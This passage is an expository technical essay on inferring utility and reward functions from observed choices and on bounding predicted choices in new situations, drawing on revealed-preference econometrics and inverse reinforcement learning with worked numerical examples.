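# Inferring utilities from behaviour, and predicting choices from all the utilities that fit

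## Inferring a utility function and predicting a choice: two questions about the same data

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often explain a choice by supposing that the person or machine making it was maximising a utility function. This function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. When an action can lead to several outcomes, they assume the agent maximises expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. An observer can't inspect the function directly and has to infer it from behaviour, such as a shopping record or a log of car journeys.

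Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, traces the practice in economics to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on the conditions that an individual's choices must meet if they come from optimising, and credits Afriat (1967) and Varian (1982) with extending it to extrapolate from recorded choices to unrecorded ones. Machine learning has its own version, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its actions over many steps. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey that field together with its econometric counterpart, dynamic discrete choice, and find that the two use much the same mathematics for different purposes. Econometricians mostly want to forecast the effect of a policy before anyone tries it, while machine-learning researchers mostly want to train an agent from an expert's demonstrations.

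Two of the survey's examples show what an inferred utility function is useful for. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records contain almost no variation in the tax from which to estimate the effect of lowering it. Gillingham and colleagues used behaviour under the high tax to estimate what Danes want from their cars, then computed the market outcome at other tax rates. In their model, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel benefited most citizens, raised tax revenue and reduced emissions. For Google Maps, Barnes and colleagues fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The routes can be good even if the fitted parameters don't match the travellers' true preferences.

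We can ask two questions about the same data. The first is which utility functions fit the recorded choices. The second is what an agent with any of those functions might do, and what it would certainly not do, in a situation the data doesn't cover. We can sometimes answer the second question well without a good answer to the first.

### The compatible set and the predicted choice set

Suppose an observer has watched an agent in $n$ situations. A situation $m$ consists of a menu of actions $A(m)$ and, for each action $a$ on the menu, the probability $p_m(o \mid a)$ of each outcome $o$. Write

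$$u_m(a)=\sum_o p_m(o\mid a)\,u(o)$$

for the expected utility of action $a$ in situation $m$. The data $D$ are a list of situations $m_1,\dots,m_n$ with the action $x_i$ that the agent took in each.

Choices reveal nothing about utility until the observer adds a behavioural model, an assumed rule that turns a utility function into choices. The simplest is exact maximisation: the agent always takes an action with the highest expected utility. Under that rule the utility functions that explain the data are

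$$U(D)=\{\,u : x_i\in\arg\max_{a\in A(m_i)}u_{m_i}(a)\ \text{ for every } i\,\}.$$

This is the compatible set. Econometricians call it the identified set, and in inverse reinforcement learning it goes by the name of feasible set, as in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026). If the data and assumptions narrow it to a single function, the utility is point-identified; if they leave several, it is partially identified. (Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes no choice under exact maximisation, so functions that differ only in this way count as one.)

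More data of the same sort will often not shrink the set of utility functions that fit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two candidate functions produce the same behaviour, the data have the same distribution under both, so no statistical method that uses those data alone can tell them apart.

The second question has its own object, the predicted choice set:

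$$C(m;D)=\bigcup_{u\in U(D)}\arg\max_{a\in A(m)}u_m(a).$$

The prediction for situation $m$ is the set of actions that are best under at least one compatible utility. An observer can rule out every other action. If the set contains only one action, the prediction is definite, even if many utilities are compatible. The interesting situations are out-of-distribution, meaning that the environment, price, menu or probability differs from those observed. A question about the observed conditions is in-distribution.

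Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) draw this contrast in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* when they compare their work with earlier research on the partial identifiability of rewards. Their stated aim is to find the set of actions an AI system might take when the observer does not know its world model, meaning its beliefs about how its actions and other events cause outcomes. They do not necessarily aim to describe the world models compatible with its observed behaviour.

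Molinari distinguishes the sharp identification region, which contains exactly the values that could have produced the data, from an outer region, which contains all of those and perhaps some others. Outer regions are often much easier to compute. Using one in place of $U(D)$ may enlarge the predicted choice set but cannot shrink it, so any action the prediction excludes is still correctly excluded. An algorithm that returns only one well-fitting utility may instead exclude an action that another compatible agent would take. When the prediction is a number, such as a quantity bought, sharp bounds are the narrowest that the data and assumptions imply, and every value inside them is possible.

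For a situation already in the data, the predicted choice set contains the observed choice by construction. A utility function is in $U(D)$ only if it makes $x_i$ a best action in $m_i$, so predicting $x_i$ in $m_i$ does not test it. Imitation learning, which fits behaviour without inferring goals, also reproduces the observed choices, but *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* notes that a copy of behaviour on one fixed task does not carry over to a new environment.

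An observed choice only has to be "a best action", so ties are allowed. A constant utility function, such as one that assigns zero to every outcome, makes all actions tie, so it belongs to $U(D)$ whatever the data. It also makes every action on any new menu a best action. This one function is enough to make the predicted choice set the whole menu, so the prediction never rules out any action.

An observer can rule out a constant utility function in several ways. One is to require the chosen action to be the only best one, as the examples below do. Another is to assume there is no indifference, for instance by holding that a consumer always prefers more. A third is to record how often the agent takes each action and suppose that choice is noisy. A constant utility then implies equal frequencies, which real data will usually contradict. Partial ties cause the same problem on a smaller scale,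 since a function that ties two outcomes leaves open any later choice between them. Near-ties don't cause this problem under exact maximisation, where utilities of 0.001 and 0 yield the same choice as 1 and 0.

### Decisions in sequence

Much of the machine-learning work concerns agents that act again and again, where each act changes what they can do next. The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after doing $a$ in state $s$. Those three things make up the environment. A reward function $r(s,a)$ attaches a number to each state and action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward for every step of delay. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value of a policy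 from state $s$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],$$

and the model has the agent follow a policy that makes this as large as possible.

To compare single actions one needs the value of doing $a$ now and acting optimally ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

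The equation has exactly one solution. As Rawat and Rust explain for the closely related equation for $V$, putting a guess through the right-hand side multiplies its error by at most $\gamma$, so repeating this from any starting guess converges to the solution. An optimal agent in state $s$ takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a)$. The earlier formulas need little change. The compatible set now contains the reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal, and the predicted choice set for a state in a new environment contains every action with the highest $Q$ under at least one of those functions. $Q$ depends on the transition probabilities, so a change of environment can change the best action even if the reward function stays the same.

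People in the same recorded state do not all do the same thing, and exact maximisation has no account of this. The usual repair is softmax choice:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}.$$

Better actions are more likely, and as the noise parameter $\sigma$ falls to zero the rule becomes exact maximisation. (In most of this literature $Q$ is itself a smoothed version that allows for the agent's future noise.) The two fields interpret the formula differently. In the econometric interpretation, the agent always takes its best action but has passing preferences that the observer cannot see, while in the machine-learning one, the agent gains something from randomness itself. Rawat and Rust are not persuaded that a person would care about the randomness of a policy for its own sake. Under either interpretation, every action has positive probability, so to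 predict a choice the observer cannot rule any action out and has to work with the range of probabilities across the compatible rewards.

### Swapping the destinations

A very small environment shows how a reward that fits perfectly can mislead. From the start state, the agent can choose L, which leads to place A, or R, which leads to place B. Either way, it then stays there. The agent picks L.

One reward function that fits gives a reward of 1 for every step spent in A. Another gives a reward of 1 for taking action L, wherever it leads. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first makes L worth $0.9+0.9^2+0.9^3+\dots=9$ and R worth 0. The second makes L worth 1 and R worth 0. L is the only best action under both. We can now swap the destinations, so that L leads to B and R leads to A.

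| Reward function | L before | R before | L after | R after | Predicted choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step in A | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | R |
| 1 for the act L | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | L |

The predicted choice set after the swap is the whole menu. Seeing the agent pick L more times before the swap would not help the observer narrow it. Noisy choice does not help either. If we scale the first reward down to one ninth per step, both functions give L a value of 1 before the swap, and with $\sigma=1$ the agent picks L about 73 per cent of the time under either reward. After the swap, it still picks L about 73 per cent of the time under the reward on the act, but only about 27 per cent of the time under the reward on the place.

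Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use a notation that makes the cause easy to see. They let the reward depend on the next state as well, so that it attaches to a whole transition: state, action, next state. Before the swap, going from the start to B by way of L was impossible. The reward on an impossible transition has no effect on behaviour, so it can take any value at all without spoiling the fit. After the swap, that transition is one of the only two on offer from the start. (Other changes to a reward also leave behaviour untouched, for example those that, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes, shift the values of all actions in a state by the same amount.)

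The agent may well want to be in A, as most readers will feel, but that conclusion rests entirely on an assumption about what agents care about. An observer who assumes that reward depends only on where the agent is can rule out a reward for the act itself. Infinitely many functions still fit, including every one that gives A more than B, and they all predict R after the swap.

### Wide sets with one prediction, narrow sets with two

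That last step shows one way the two questions differ. A holiday example illustrates both questions. Someone chooses a week at the sea over a week in the mountains, and a week in the mountains over a week at home. Since the scale is arbitrary, we can set the utility of the sea at 1 and of home at 0. The utility of the mountains, $t$, can then be anything between 0 and 1, and the recorded choices don't narrow it further.

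If this person must choose between the sea and home, a menu they have not faced, every compatible utility predicts the sea, whatever the value of $t$. If the choice is instead between the mountains for certain and a ticket with an even chance of the sea or home, the prediction depends on $t$. The ticket has an expected utility of 0.5, so $t=0.49$ predicts the ticket and $t=0.51$ predicts the mountains, and the observer can rule out neither choice. The distance between two utilities is a poor guide here to whether their predictions agree. The values 0.51 and 0.99 both predict the mountains, even though they are much further apart than 0.49 and 0.51.

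How much such a flip matters depends on what the answer is used for. At $t=0.49$ the agent loses only 0.01 by taking the mountains, so an adviser who mistakenly picks the mountains for them does little harm. But a travel company deciding whether to hold a room in the mountains needs to predict the agent's choice correctly.

Skalse and colleagues turn the point into a general condition. Let $f$ be the function that takes a reward and returns the data it would generate, and let $g$ be the function that takes a reward and returns whatever the observer wants to know, such as the choice in a new environment. The data source is sufficient for that purpose if

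$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\ \Longrightarrow\ g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$. Whatever ambiguity then remains in the reward does no harm, because all the candidates give the same answer.

The condition must hold whatever the data turn out to be, which is stricter than a forecaster with one data set needs. Suppose the observer also learns how the holidaymaker chose between the mountains and a ticket with a 60 per cent chance of the sea. If they took the mountains, $t$ is above 0.6, so they would also choose the mountains over the even-chance ticket. If they took the ticket, $t$ is below 0.6, and the observer still can't predict the choice between the mountains and the even-chance ticket. The extra question therefore fails the condition, even though one of its two possible answers gives a definite prediction.

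### Never optimal, and beaten by a single rival

To rule out an action, the obvious method is to look for a better one. If some alternative does better under every compatible utility, the action is plainly never chosen. The converse fails. Take two compatible utilities and three actions with these payoffs:

| Action | Under the first utility | Under the second utility |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
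| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The agent takes a under the first utility and b under the second. Action c is never optimal, so the predicted choice set is {a, b}. But neither a nor b beats c under both utilities, so an observer who compares c with one other action at a time will never rule it out.

Decision theorists know the distinction from problems in which the utility is known and the probabilities are not. An option is E-admissible if it maximises expected utility for at least one of the probabilities under consideration, a criterion that *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) credits to the philosopher Isaac Levi. It is maximal if no single alternative has higher expected utility under all of them. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) attributes the difference to the order of the quantifiers. A maximal option must do at least as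 well as each alternative under some probability, which may differ between alternatives, while an E-admissible option must do at least as well as all of them under the same probability. The predicted choice set applies E-admissibility to a set of utilities instead of a set of probabilities.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an example with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is somewhere between 28 and 70 per cent. Bet 1 pays 4 on heads and 0 on tails, bet 2 pays 0 and 4, bet 3 pays 3 and 2, and bet 5 pays 2.35 either way. Bet 2 is best when the probability of heads is below two fifths, bet 3 when it is between two fifths and two thirds, and bet 1 when it is above two thirds. The E-admissible bets are 1, 2 and 3, because each is best at some probability in the range. The maximal bets are those three and bet 5, which is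 never best but is included because no other bet has a higher expected payoff at every probability in the range.

A mixture of bets 2 and 3 does beat bet 5. Someone who takes bet 2 one time in five and bet 3 otherwise gains 2.4 on average whichever way the coin lands. Similarly, in the three-action example, an even lottery between a and b yields 0.5 under both utilities, against 0.4 for c. More generally, for a finite menu and a closed, bounded set of utilities that contains all averages of its members, the minimax theorem implies that an action is never optimal exactly when some lottery over the other actions beats it under every utility in the set.

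The proviso about averages matters if, for example, the payoff of c is raised to 0.6 under both utilities. Then c is still optimal under neither, but no lottery over a and b beats it under both. Under the average of the two utilities, a and b are worth 0.5 each, so c is the best action. Whether c belongs in the predicted choice set then depends on whether the average is itself compatible with the data. If the agent maximises exactly and the form of the utility is not otherwise restricted, the average is always compatible, because an action that is best under two utilities is also best under their average. An observer who tests only a few compatible utilities and ignores their averages can therefore exclude an action that the agent might well take.

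In practice, the search for a single rival is a good first pass, because the options it removes don't need to be checked again. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* suggests running it first and then solving a linear program for each remaining option, to see whether any one member of the set makes that option best.

The gap also affects how to read Bellot and colleagues, who call a decision provably sub-optimal if it is optimal under no valid world model, and then state that an observer can rule it out if and only if one alternative beats it under every valid model. With only two decisions, as in their medical example, the two conditions are equivalent. With three or more, the "only if" depends on the structure of the set of compatible models. It holds when the models can vary the payoff of each decision separately, because one of them then gives the decision its highest possible payoff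 and every alternative its lowest. If an alternative still beats the decision under that model, the alternative's lowest payoff is above the decision's highest, so it beats the decision under every valid model. In the three-action table, the payoffs of a and b are tied together, since each is low only where the other is high, so the equivalence fails.

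## Consumers facing new prices and new menus

Economists who study consumer demand have studied together how to infer utilities and how to predict choices for more than forty years. In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, Varian (1982) showed how to test whether a record of purchases is consistent with utility maximisation, recover the preferences behind it, and forecast demand at prices the consumer has not yet faced, all without assuming a formula for the utility function. A treasury needs such forecasts when it plans a new tax.

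### What a purchase reveals

At observation $i$ a consumer faces a list of prices $p_i$ and buys a bundle $x_i$, which lists the quantity of each good. The bundle costs $p_i\cdot x_i$. If another bundle $x_j$ would have cost no more at those prices, the consumer could have bought it instead, so $x_i$ must be at least as good, written $x_i R^0 x_j$. If $x_j$ would have cost strictly less, the consumer could also have afforded a slightly better bundle close to $x_j$, so $x_i$ must be strictly better than $x_j$, written $x_i P^0 x_j$. This last step assumes local nonsatiation, which means that every bundle has a better one close by, and so excludes the constant utility function.

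These comparisons link into chains. If $x_1 R^0 x_2$ and $x_2 R^0 x_3$, then $x_1$ is at least as good as $x_3$, even if the consumer could never have afforded $x_3$ when buying $x_1$. Let $R$ stand for a comparison through a chain of any length. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, is the requirement that

$$x_i\,R\,x_j\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{not } x_j\,P^0\,x_i .$$

A record fails if a chain of comparisons shows one bundle to be at least as good as another but a direct comparison shows it to be strictly worse.

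Any consumer who maximises a nonsatiated utility function satisfies GARP. Afriat's theorem adds the converse: if a finite record satisfies GARP, some well-behaved utility function explains every purchase in it. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) credits the result to Afriat (1967), Diewert (1973) and Varian. The theorem also supplies a recipe. GARP holds exactly when there are numbers $u_i$ and positive numbers $\lambda_i$ that satisfy Afriat's inequalities,

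$$u_j\le u_i+\lambda_i\,p_i\cdot(x_j-x_i)\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

and from any such numbers we can build a utility function that fits:

$$U(x)=\min_i\{\,u_i+\lambda_i\,p_i\cdot(x-x_i)\,\}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility of the bundle $x_i$, and $\lambda_i$ is roughly what one more unit of money was worth to the consumer at the time. Any bundle $x$ that the consumer could afford at observation $i$ has $p_i\cdot(x-x_i)\le 0$, so its utility is at most $u_i$. The inequalities guarantee that $x_i$ itself has utility $u_i$, so the recipe gives no affordable bundle a higher utility than $x_i$.

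*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats the theorem as a form of inverse reinforcement learning and notes that the number of steps needed to check GARP is proportional to the cube of the number of observations. It also points out that the recovered utility is only ordinal. Any increasing transformation of a utility function that fits the data will also fit, so purchases with certain outcomes leave more undetermined than the function's additive constant and scale.

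Real consumers often violate GARP. In the data behind *GARP-EFM* (2026), only 20 of 154 consumers satisfy it over all 50 of their recorded choices. For the other 134, the compatible set is empty, so it cannot produce a forecast. The paper instead generates artificial consumers who satisfy GARP and trains a forecasting model on them, so the forecast draws on the theory without requiring each person to satisfy it.

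### Two purchases and a new budget

Varian's forecast adds the unknown purchase to the record and checks whether the longer record still passes. At new prices $p_0$ with an amount $m_0$ to spend, it consists of every bundle in

$$S(p_0,m_0)=\{\,x_0 : p_0\cdot x_0=m_0 \text{ and the data together with } (p_0,x_0) \text{ satisfy GARP}\,\}.$$

Economists define the support set as the bundles $x_0$ on the new budget that can be added to the record of old purchases without violating the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). By Afriat's theorem, the longer record satisfies GARP exactly when a single nonsatiated utility function explains both the old purchases and the new one. That function belongs to the compatible set of the old data and makes $x_0$ a best purchase at the new budget. The support set is therefore the predicted choice set for nonsatiated utilities, and we can compute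 it without constructing a utility function.

Suppose a consumer buys 6 units of one good and 2 of another, written $(6,2)$, at prices $(1,2)$. On another day, at prices $(2,1)$, the same consumer buys $(2,6)$. Each purchase costs 10, and the other bundle would have cost 14 each time. Neither purchase therefore reveals which bundle the consumer prefers, and the record satisfies GARP.

Suppose the prices are now $(1,1)$ and the consumer has 8 to spend and buys $(q,\,8-q)$. Both old bundles also cost 8 at these prices, so the new bundle must be at least as good as either. At the old prices $(1,2)$, the new bundle would have cost $q+2(8-q)=16-q$. If $q$ is above 6, this is less than the 10 the consumer spent on $(6,2)$, so $(6,2)$ must be strictly better than the new bundle, which is a contradiction. At prices $(2,1)$, the new bundle would have cost $8+q$, and the same argument with $(2,6)$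 rules out any $q$ below 2. Values of $q$ from 2 to 6 lead to no contradiction, so GARP allows them and excludes the other half of the budget line.

Infinitely many utilities fit the two purchases. With $u_1=u_2=0$, Afriat's inequalities hold for any positive $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and for a bundle $(y,z)$ the recipe gives

$$U(y,z)=\min\{\lambda_1(y+2z-10),\ \lambda_2(2y+z-10)\}.$$

On the new budget line this equals the smaller of $\lambda_1(6-q)$ and $\lambda_2(q-2)$, which is largest where the two are equal. If $\lambda_1=\lambda_2$, the consumer buys 4 units of the first good, and if $\lambda_1$ is three times $\lambda_2$, they buy 5. Varying the ratio gives every quantity strictly between 2 and 6, and other choices of $u_1$ and $u_2$ give the two endpoints, so the data can't narrow the range any further.

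An analyst who wants a single number has to add an assumption. A common one is that utility has a constant elasticity of substitution. Here that formula has two free parameters, one for the relative weight of the goods and one for how readily the consumer swaps between them. The two purchases fix both parameters, and the fitted function predicts $(4,4)$. The prediction may be good, but only the assumed formula narrows the range between 2 and 6 to 4.

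Some assumptions about preferences do not narrow the range of predictions. Economists usually assume that preferences are convex, meaning roughly that a consumer likes a mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse of them. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) restates the known result that when every budget is linear, any data that fit some utility function also fit one with convex preferences. A forecast only adds one more linear budget to the data, so assuming convexity leaves the range at 2 to 6.

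### Ties, and why a repeat needs its own assumption

When a consumer faces the old prices $(1,2)$ with the old 10 to spend, GARP allows any bundle on the budget line, from no units of the first good to 10, and doesn't require the consumer to buy $(6,2)$ again. Every other bundle on the line costs the same as $(6,2)$, so each is at least as good as the other and there is no strict comparison to contradict. The second observation doesn't rule out any of these bundles, because the consumer can't afford $(2,6)$ at those prices.

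A single utility function shows how this can happen. Let each unit of the first good be worth 1, each of the first six units of the second good be worth 2, and further units of the second good be worth nothing. At prices $(1,2)$ with 10 to spend, every bundle on the budget line is worth 10, so any of them is an optimal purchase. At prices $(2,1)$ the unique best purchase is $(2,6)$. The function fits both observations, but if the consumer faces prices $(1,2)$ again with the same budget, it allows any bundle on the budget line.

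To predict that a consumer facing the old budget will repeat the old purchase, the observer has to assume that demand is single-valued, meaning each budget has exactly one best bundle. The matching condition is the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP), which requires that if $x_i R x_j$ and the two bundles differ, then $x_j R^0 x_i$ does not hold. Any other purchase on the old budget line would be exactly as good as $(6,2)$, which SARP rules out, so the only predicted purchase is $(6,2)$. At prices $(1,1)$ with 8 to spend, the predicted range under SARP is still 2 to 6.

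### British households and the price of food

The example at prices $(1,1)$ worked well because the consumer had exactly 8 to spend. With other amounts, the same two purchases are much less informative:

| Amount to spend at prices (1,1) | Units of the first good that GARP leaves |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0 to 6, the whole line |
| 8 | 2 to 6 |
| 9 | more than 1 and less than 8 |
| 10 | more than 0 and less than 10 |

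With 6 to spend, the consumer can't afford either old bundle, so the new purchase reveals nothing about them and can't contradict the earlier choices. With 10 to spend, the consumer can afford both old bundles so easily that only an extreme new purchase would conflict with those choices.

Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2008), in *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses*, dealt with this by using more than one purchase at each set of prices. In a household survey, families who face the same prices have different amounts to spend. Researchers can use their purchases to estimate an expansion path, a curve that shows how purchases change with total spending while prices stay fixed. For any new budget, they follow each path to the bundle that costs the new amount at the new prices and apply SARP to those bundles. If, at given prices, our consumer always split spending in the same proportions,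 the path at prices $(1,2)$ would pass through $(7.5,\,2.5)$ and the path at prices $(2,1)$ through $(2.5,\,7.5)$. With 10 to spend at prices $(1,1)$, the range would be 2.5 to 7.5 instead of almost the whole line. If households never buy less of a good when they have more to spend, no other points on the same paths give tighter bounds.

The working-paper version, Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2005), describes the application in detail. It uses data on 40,731 households, all couples with children and a car, from the British Family Expenditure Survey for 1975 to 1999. The authors grouped spending into food, other non-durable goods and services. They treated each year's prices as common to all households and estimated one expansion path per year. They then forecast demand as the relative price of food rose in 41 steps from 10 per cent below a central value to 10 per cent above it.

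The bounds were tight where the 25 observed price combinations lie close together. For a household at the 25th percentile of total spending, a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of food from its 1985 level would raise food purchases by between 0 and 1.02 per cent. At the 75th percentile, the range was 0 to 3.05 per cent. These ranges are narrow as forecasts of how much food households will buy, but wide as estimates of the price elasticity (the percentage response to a 1 per cent price change), because they run from no response to a strong one.

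Outside the span of the observed prices, the bounds widened quickly. Blundell and colleagues could not even rule out that households would stop buying food if its price rose by more than 5 per cent. Our two-purchase consumer shows why. Suppose prices are $(3,1)$, so that the first good is relatively more expensive than in either observation, and the consumer has 12 to spend, exactly enough for the old bundle $(2,6)$. The second purchase rules out buying more than 2 units of the first good, but nothing rules out buying none. Both observations come from prices at which the first good was relatively cheaper, so they can place an upper limit on how much of it the consumer buys now, but not a minimum. Any minimum has to come from an assumption about utility, such as that people need to eat.

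New data help most when they fall on the side where data are missing. Suppose we also learn that the consumer bought $(4,4)$ at prices $(3,2)$. The consumer bought 4 units of the first good even though it was relatively more expensive than at $(1,1)$, so with 8 to spend at $(1,1)$ the range narrows from 2–6 to 4–6. With three or more goods, closeness in price does not reliably predict which observations will help. Blundell and colleagues prove that a new observation tightens the forecast only if its budget plane passes through the existing support set. They construct a case in which an observation at prices arbitrarily close to the new ones does not tighten the forecast, but one at much more distant prices does.

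The households did not satisfy revealed preference over the whole period, so the authors looked for the smallest adjustments to the estimated purchases that would make them consistent, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. Food purchases in the mid-1970s needed to be about 15 per cent higher, but by 1980 they needed almost no correction. The authors read this as a slow drift in tastes away from food, and for the years after 1980 their test did not reject a stable utility function (p = 0.16). The drift matters for forecasting because the argument assumes that households will have the same utility function when they make the new purchase as when they made the old ones.

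The method also treats the average household of a given type as a single consumer. Even if each person maximises their own utility, their average choices may not match those of any single utility maximiser, so the next step is to let utilities differ between people.

### From one consumer to a population

When people's preferences differ, an observer sees what share of people chooses each option but not how preferences are distributed among them. Manski (2007), in *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, showed how to use the observed shares to narrow down the possible distributions of preference types, then work out what each remaining distribution implies for a menu nobody has faced. One of his applications assumes only that everyone has strict preferences, meaning no ties between options.

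Suppose 70 per cent of people choose *a* when offered *a* or *b*, and 60 per cent choose *a* when offered *a* or *c*. A shop is about to offer all three. Without ties, there are six possible rankings of the options. *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior* (Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues, 2023) lists what a person with each ranking chooses from each pair. The last two columns here show two populations that both produce the observed shares.

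| Ranking, best first | From a and b | From a and c | From all three | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | a | a | 30% | 60% |
| a, c, b | a | a | a | 0% | 0% |
| b, a, c | b | a | b | 30% | 0% |
| b, c, a | b | c | b | 0% | 30% |
| c, a, b | a | c | c | 40% | 10% |
| c, b, a | b | c | c | 0% | 0% |

Between 30 and 60 per cent of people will choose a from all three options. Only people who rank a first will do so, and they also choose it when it is paired with b or with c, so they cannot exceed 60 per cent. At most 30 per cent prefer b to a and at most 40 per cent prefer c to a, so at least 30 per cent prefer a to both. The two populations reach these limits, and blending them gives every figure in between.

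A forecast can be exact even when the data do not determine how many people hold each preference ranking. If everyone chose a over b and 60 per cent chose a over c, then exactly 60 per cent would choose a from all three. That forecast does not depend on how many of those people rank b above c, which the data do not show.

Data on a third pair can also narrow the forecast. Suppose 80 per cent choose b when offered b or c. People with the ranking c, a, b would choose c, so they make up at most 20 per cent. They are the only people who choose a over b without ranking a first, so at least 50 per cent must rank a first, and the forecast is now between 50 and 60 per cent. If 90 per cent chose b over c, the forecast would be exactly 60 per cent. If more than 90 per cent did, no population of consistent choosers could produce the data.

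Applied work more often uses the multinomial logit, a model in which each option has a fixed average utility plus an independent random term for each person. It needs only the ratios between choice shares, which here are 7 to 3 for a against b and 3 to 2 for a against c. From these it predicts that about 48 per cent will choose a from all three. The model has predicted well in some settings. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) notes that McFadden used it to predict accurately how travellers would switch when the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco Bay Area. In our example, though, the two observed shares are as consistent with 30 or 60 per cent choosing a as with 48.

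### Who was offered which menu

The range of 30 to 60 per cent assumes that the people offered a or b have the same mix of tastes as the people offered a or c, and that both groups resemble the shop's future customers. A laboratory can ensure this by assigning menus at random, but an online platform often picks the menu according to what it expects a customer to buy. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) drops the assumption and derives sharp bounds that apply even to menus absent from the data, provided the observer also knows how often people received each menu.

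If half the population in our example receives each pair, and we don't know who received which, the range for the share choosing a from all three widens from 30 points to 65. Anyone who turned down a for b or c will not choose it from all three, so at most 70 per cent of one half and 60 per cent of the other could choose a, or 65 per cent overall. We can no longer infer anything about one half from the choices of the other, so the share could also be zero: everyone who took a over b might rank c first, and everyone who took a over c might rank b first.

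Observing the same people on several menus has the opposite effect. If each person had chosen from both pairs and tastes were stable, the forecast would be the share who took a both times. But tastes may change. Kashaev and colleagues let each person's utility change in any pattern from one period to the next. They find that data on the same people over time still give more informative bounds on new choices than separate samples do. In their experiment, 2,135 people chose between pairs of lotteries, and 8 per cent of them made choices that no fixed ranking could explain. A statistical test on the whole data set did not reject a population with changing tastes.

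### A linear programme for new prices

Manski's approach needs a finite list of types, but a consumer dividing money between goods has infinitely many bundles to choose from. Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, found a finite list for this case too. They use a separate sample of consumers for each observed budget and allow each person any nonsatiated utility function.

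Revealed preference depends only on whether a bundle lies above, below or on each of the other budget lines. The lines therefore cut one another into a finite number of pieces, called patches, and all purchases on the same patch reveal the same thing. A type is a list that names one patch on each budget, and only lists free of contradictions count. Let $\nu_h$ be the unknown share of type $h$. The matrix $A_1$ records which patches each type chooses on the observed budgets, $\pi_1$ holds the observed shares of purchases on those patches, and $A_0$ records what each type chooses on the new budget. The bounds are the smallest and largest values of

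$$c\cdot A_0\nu\quad\text{subject to}\quad A_1\nu=\pi_1,\quad \nu\ge 0,\quad \sum_h\nu_h=1.$$

The list $c$ encodes the question. For the share of people who buy on certain patches, it has a 1 for those patches and a 0 for the rest. For average demand, it has the smallest quantity on each patch for the lower bound and the largest for the upper bound. Since the objective and the constraints are linear in $\nu$, this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly, although the number of types can grow large. The bounds are sharp. The earlier example with a, b and c is a small programme of the same form, with the six rankings as types. Kitamura and Stoye credit Manski with the result for such finite menus.

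We can now replace the single consumer at prices $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ with a population. Everyone has 10 to spend at those prices and 8 at the new prices $(1,1)$. The three budget lines cut each other into three patches each, ignoring purchases exactly where lines cross. There are 27 possible lists of one patch from each line, and 14 are free of contradictions. Two rules exclude 12 of the other 13. Anyone who buys more than 6 units of the first good at the new prices must also have bought more than 6 at $(1,2)$, and anyone who buys fewer than 2 must have bought more than 6 units of the second good at $(2,1)$. In the last excluded list, the consumer buys between 2 and 6 units of the first good at the new prices, but fewer than 3⅓ units of the first good at $(1,2)$ and fewer than 3⅓ units of the second at $(2,1)$. When making either of these two old purchases, the consumer could have afforded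 the other with money left over, so each would have to be strictly better than the other.

Suppose 20 per cent of people bought more than 6 units of the first good at prices $(1,2)$, 10 per cent bought more than 6 units of the second at $(2,1)$, and all other purchases fell on the middle patches. At the new prices, between 70 and 100 per cent of people will buy 2 to 6 units of the first good. The average purchase of that good will be between 1.8 and 6.4 units. The lower bound has 10 per cent of people buying none and the rest buying 2, and the upper bound has 20 per cent buying 8 and the rest buying 6. This forecast is not much wider than the one for a single consumer, and it doesn't assume that any two people share a utility function.

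In practice the observed shares come from samples, so the bounds are estimates with errors. *Adaptive Estimation of Aggregated Values of Conditional Linear Programs* (2026) corrects the bias in estimates of Kitamura and Stoye's bounds when the observer also has background data on the consumers. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* shows how to quantify the statistical uncertainty in the lower and upper limits for a new choice set.

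### Forecasting several budgets at once

A treasury usually wants to compare demand at several tax rates. Computing the bounds separately for each rate can allow combinations of purchases across the rates that no consumer would make.

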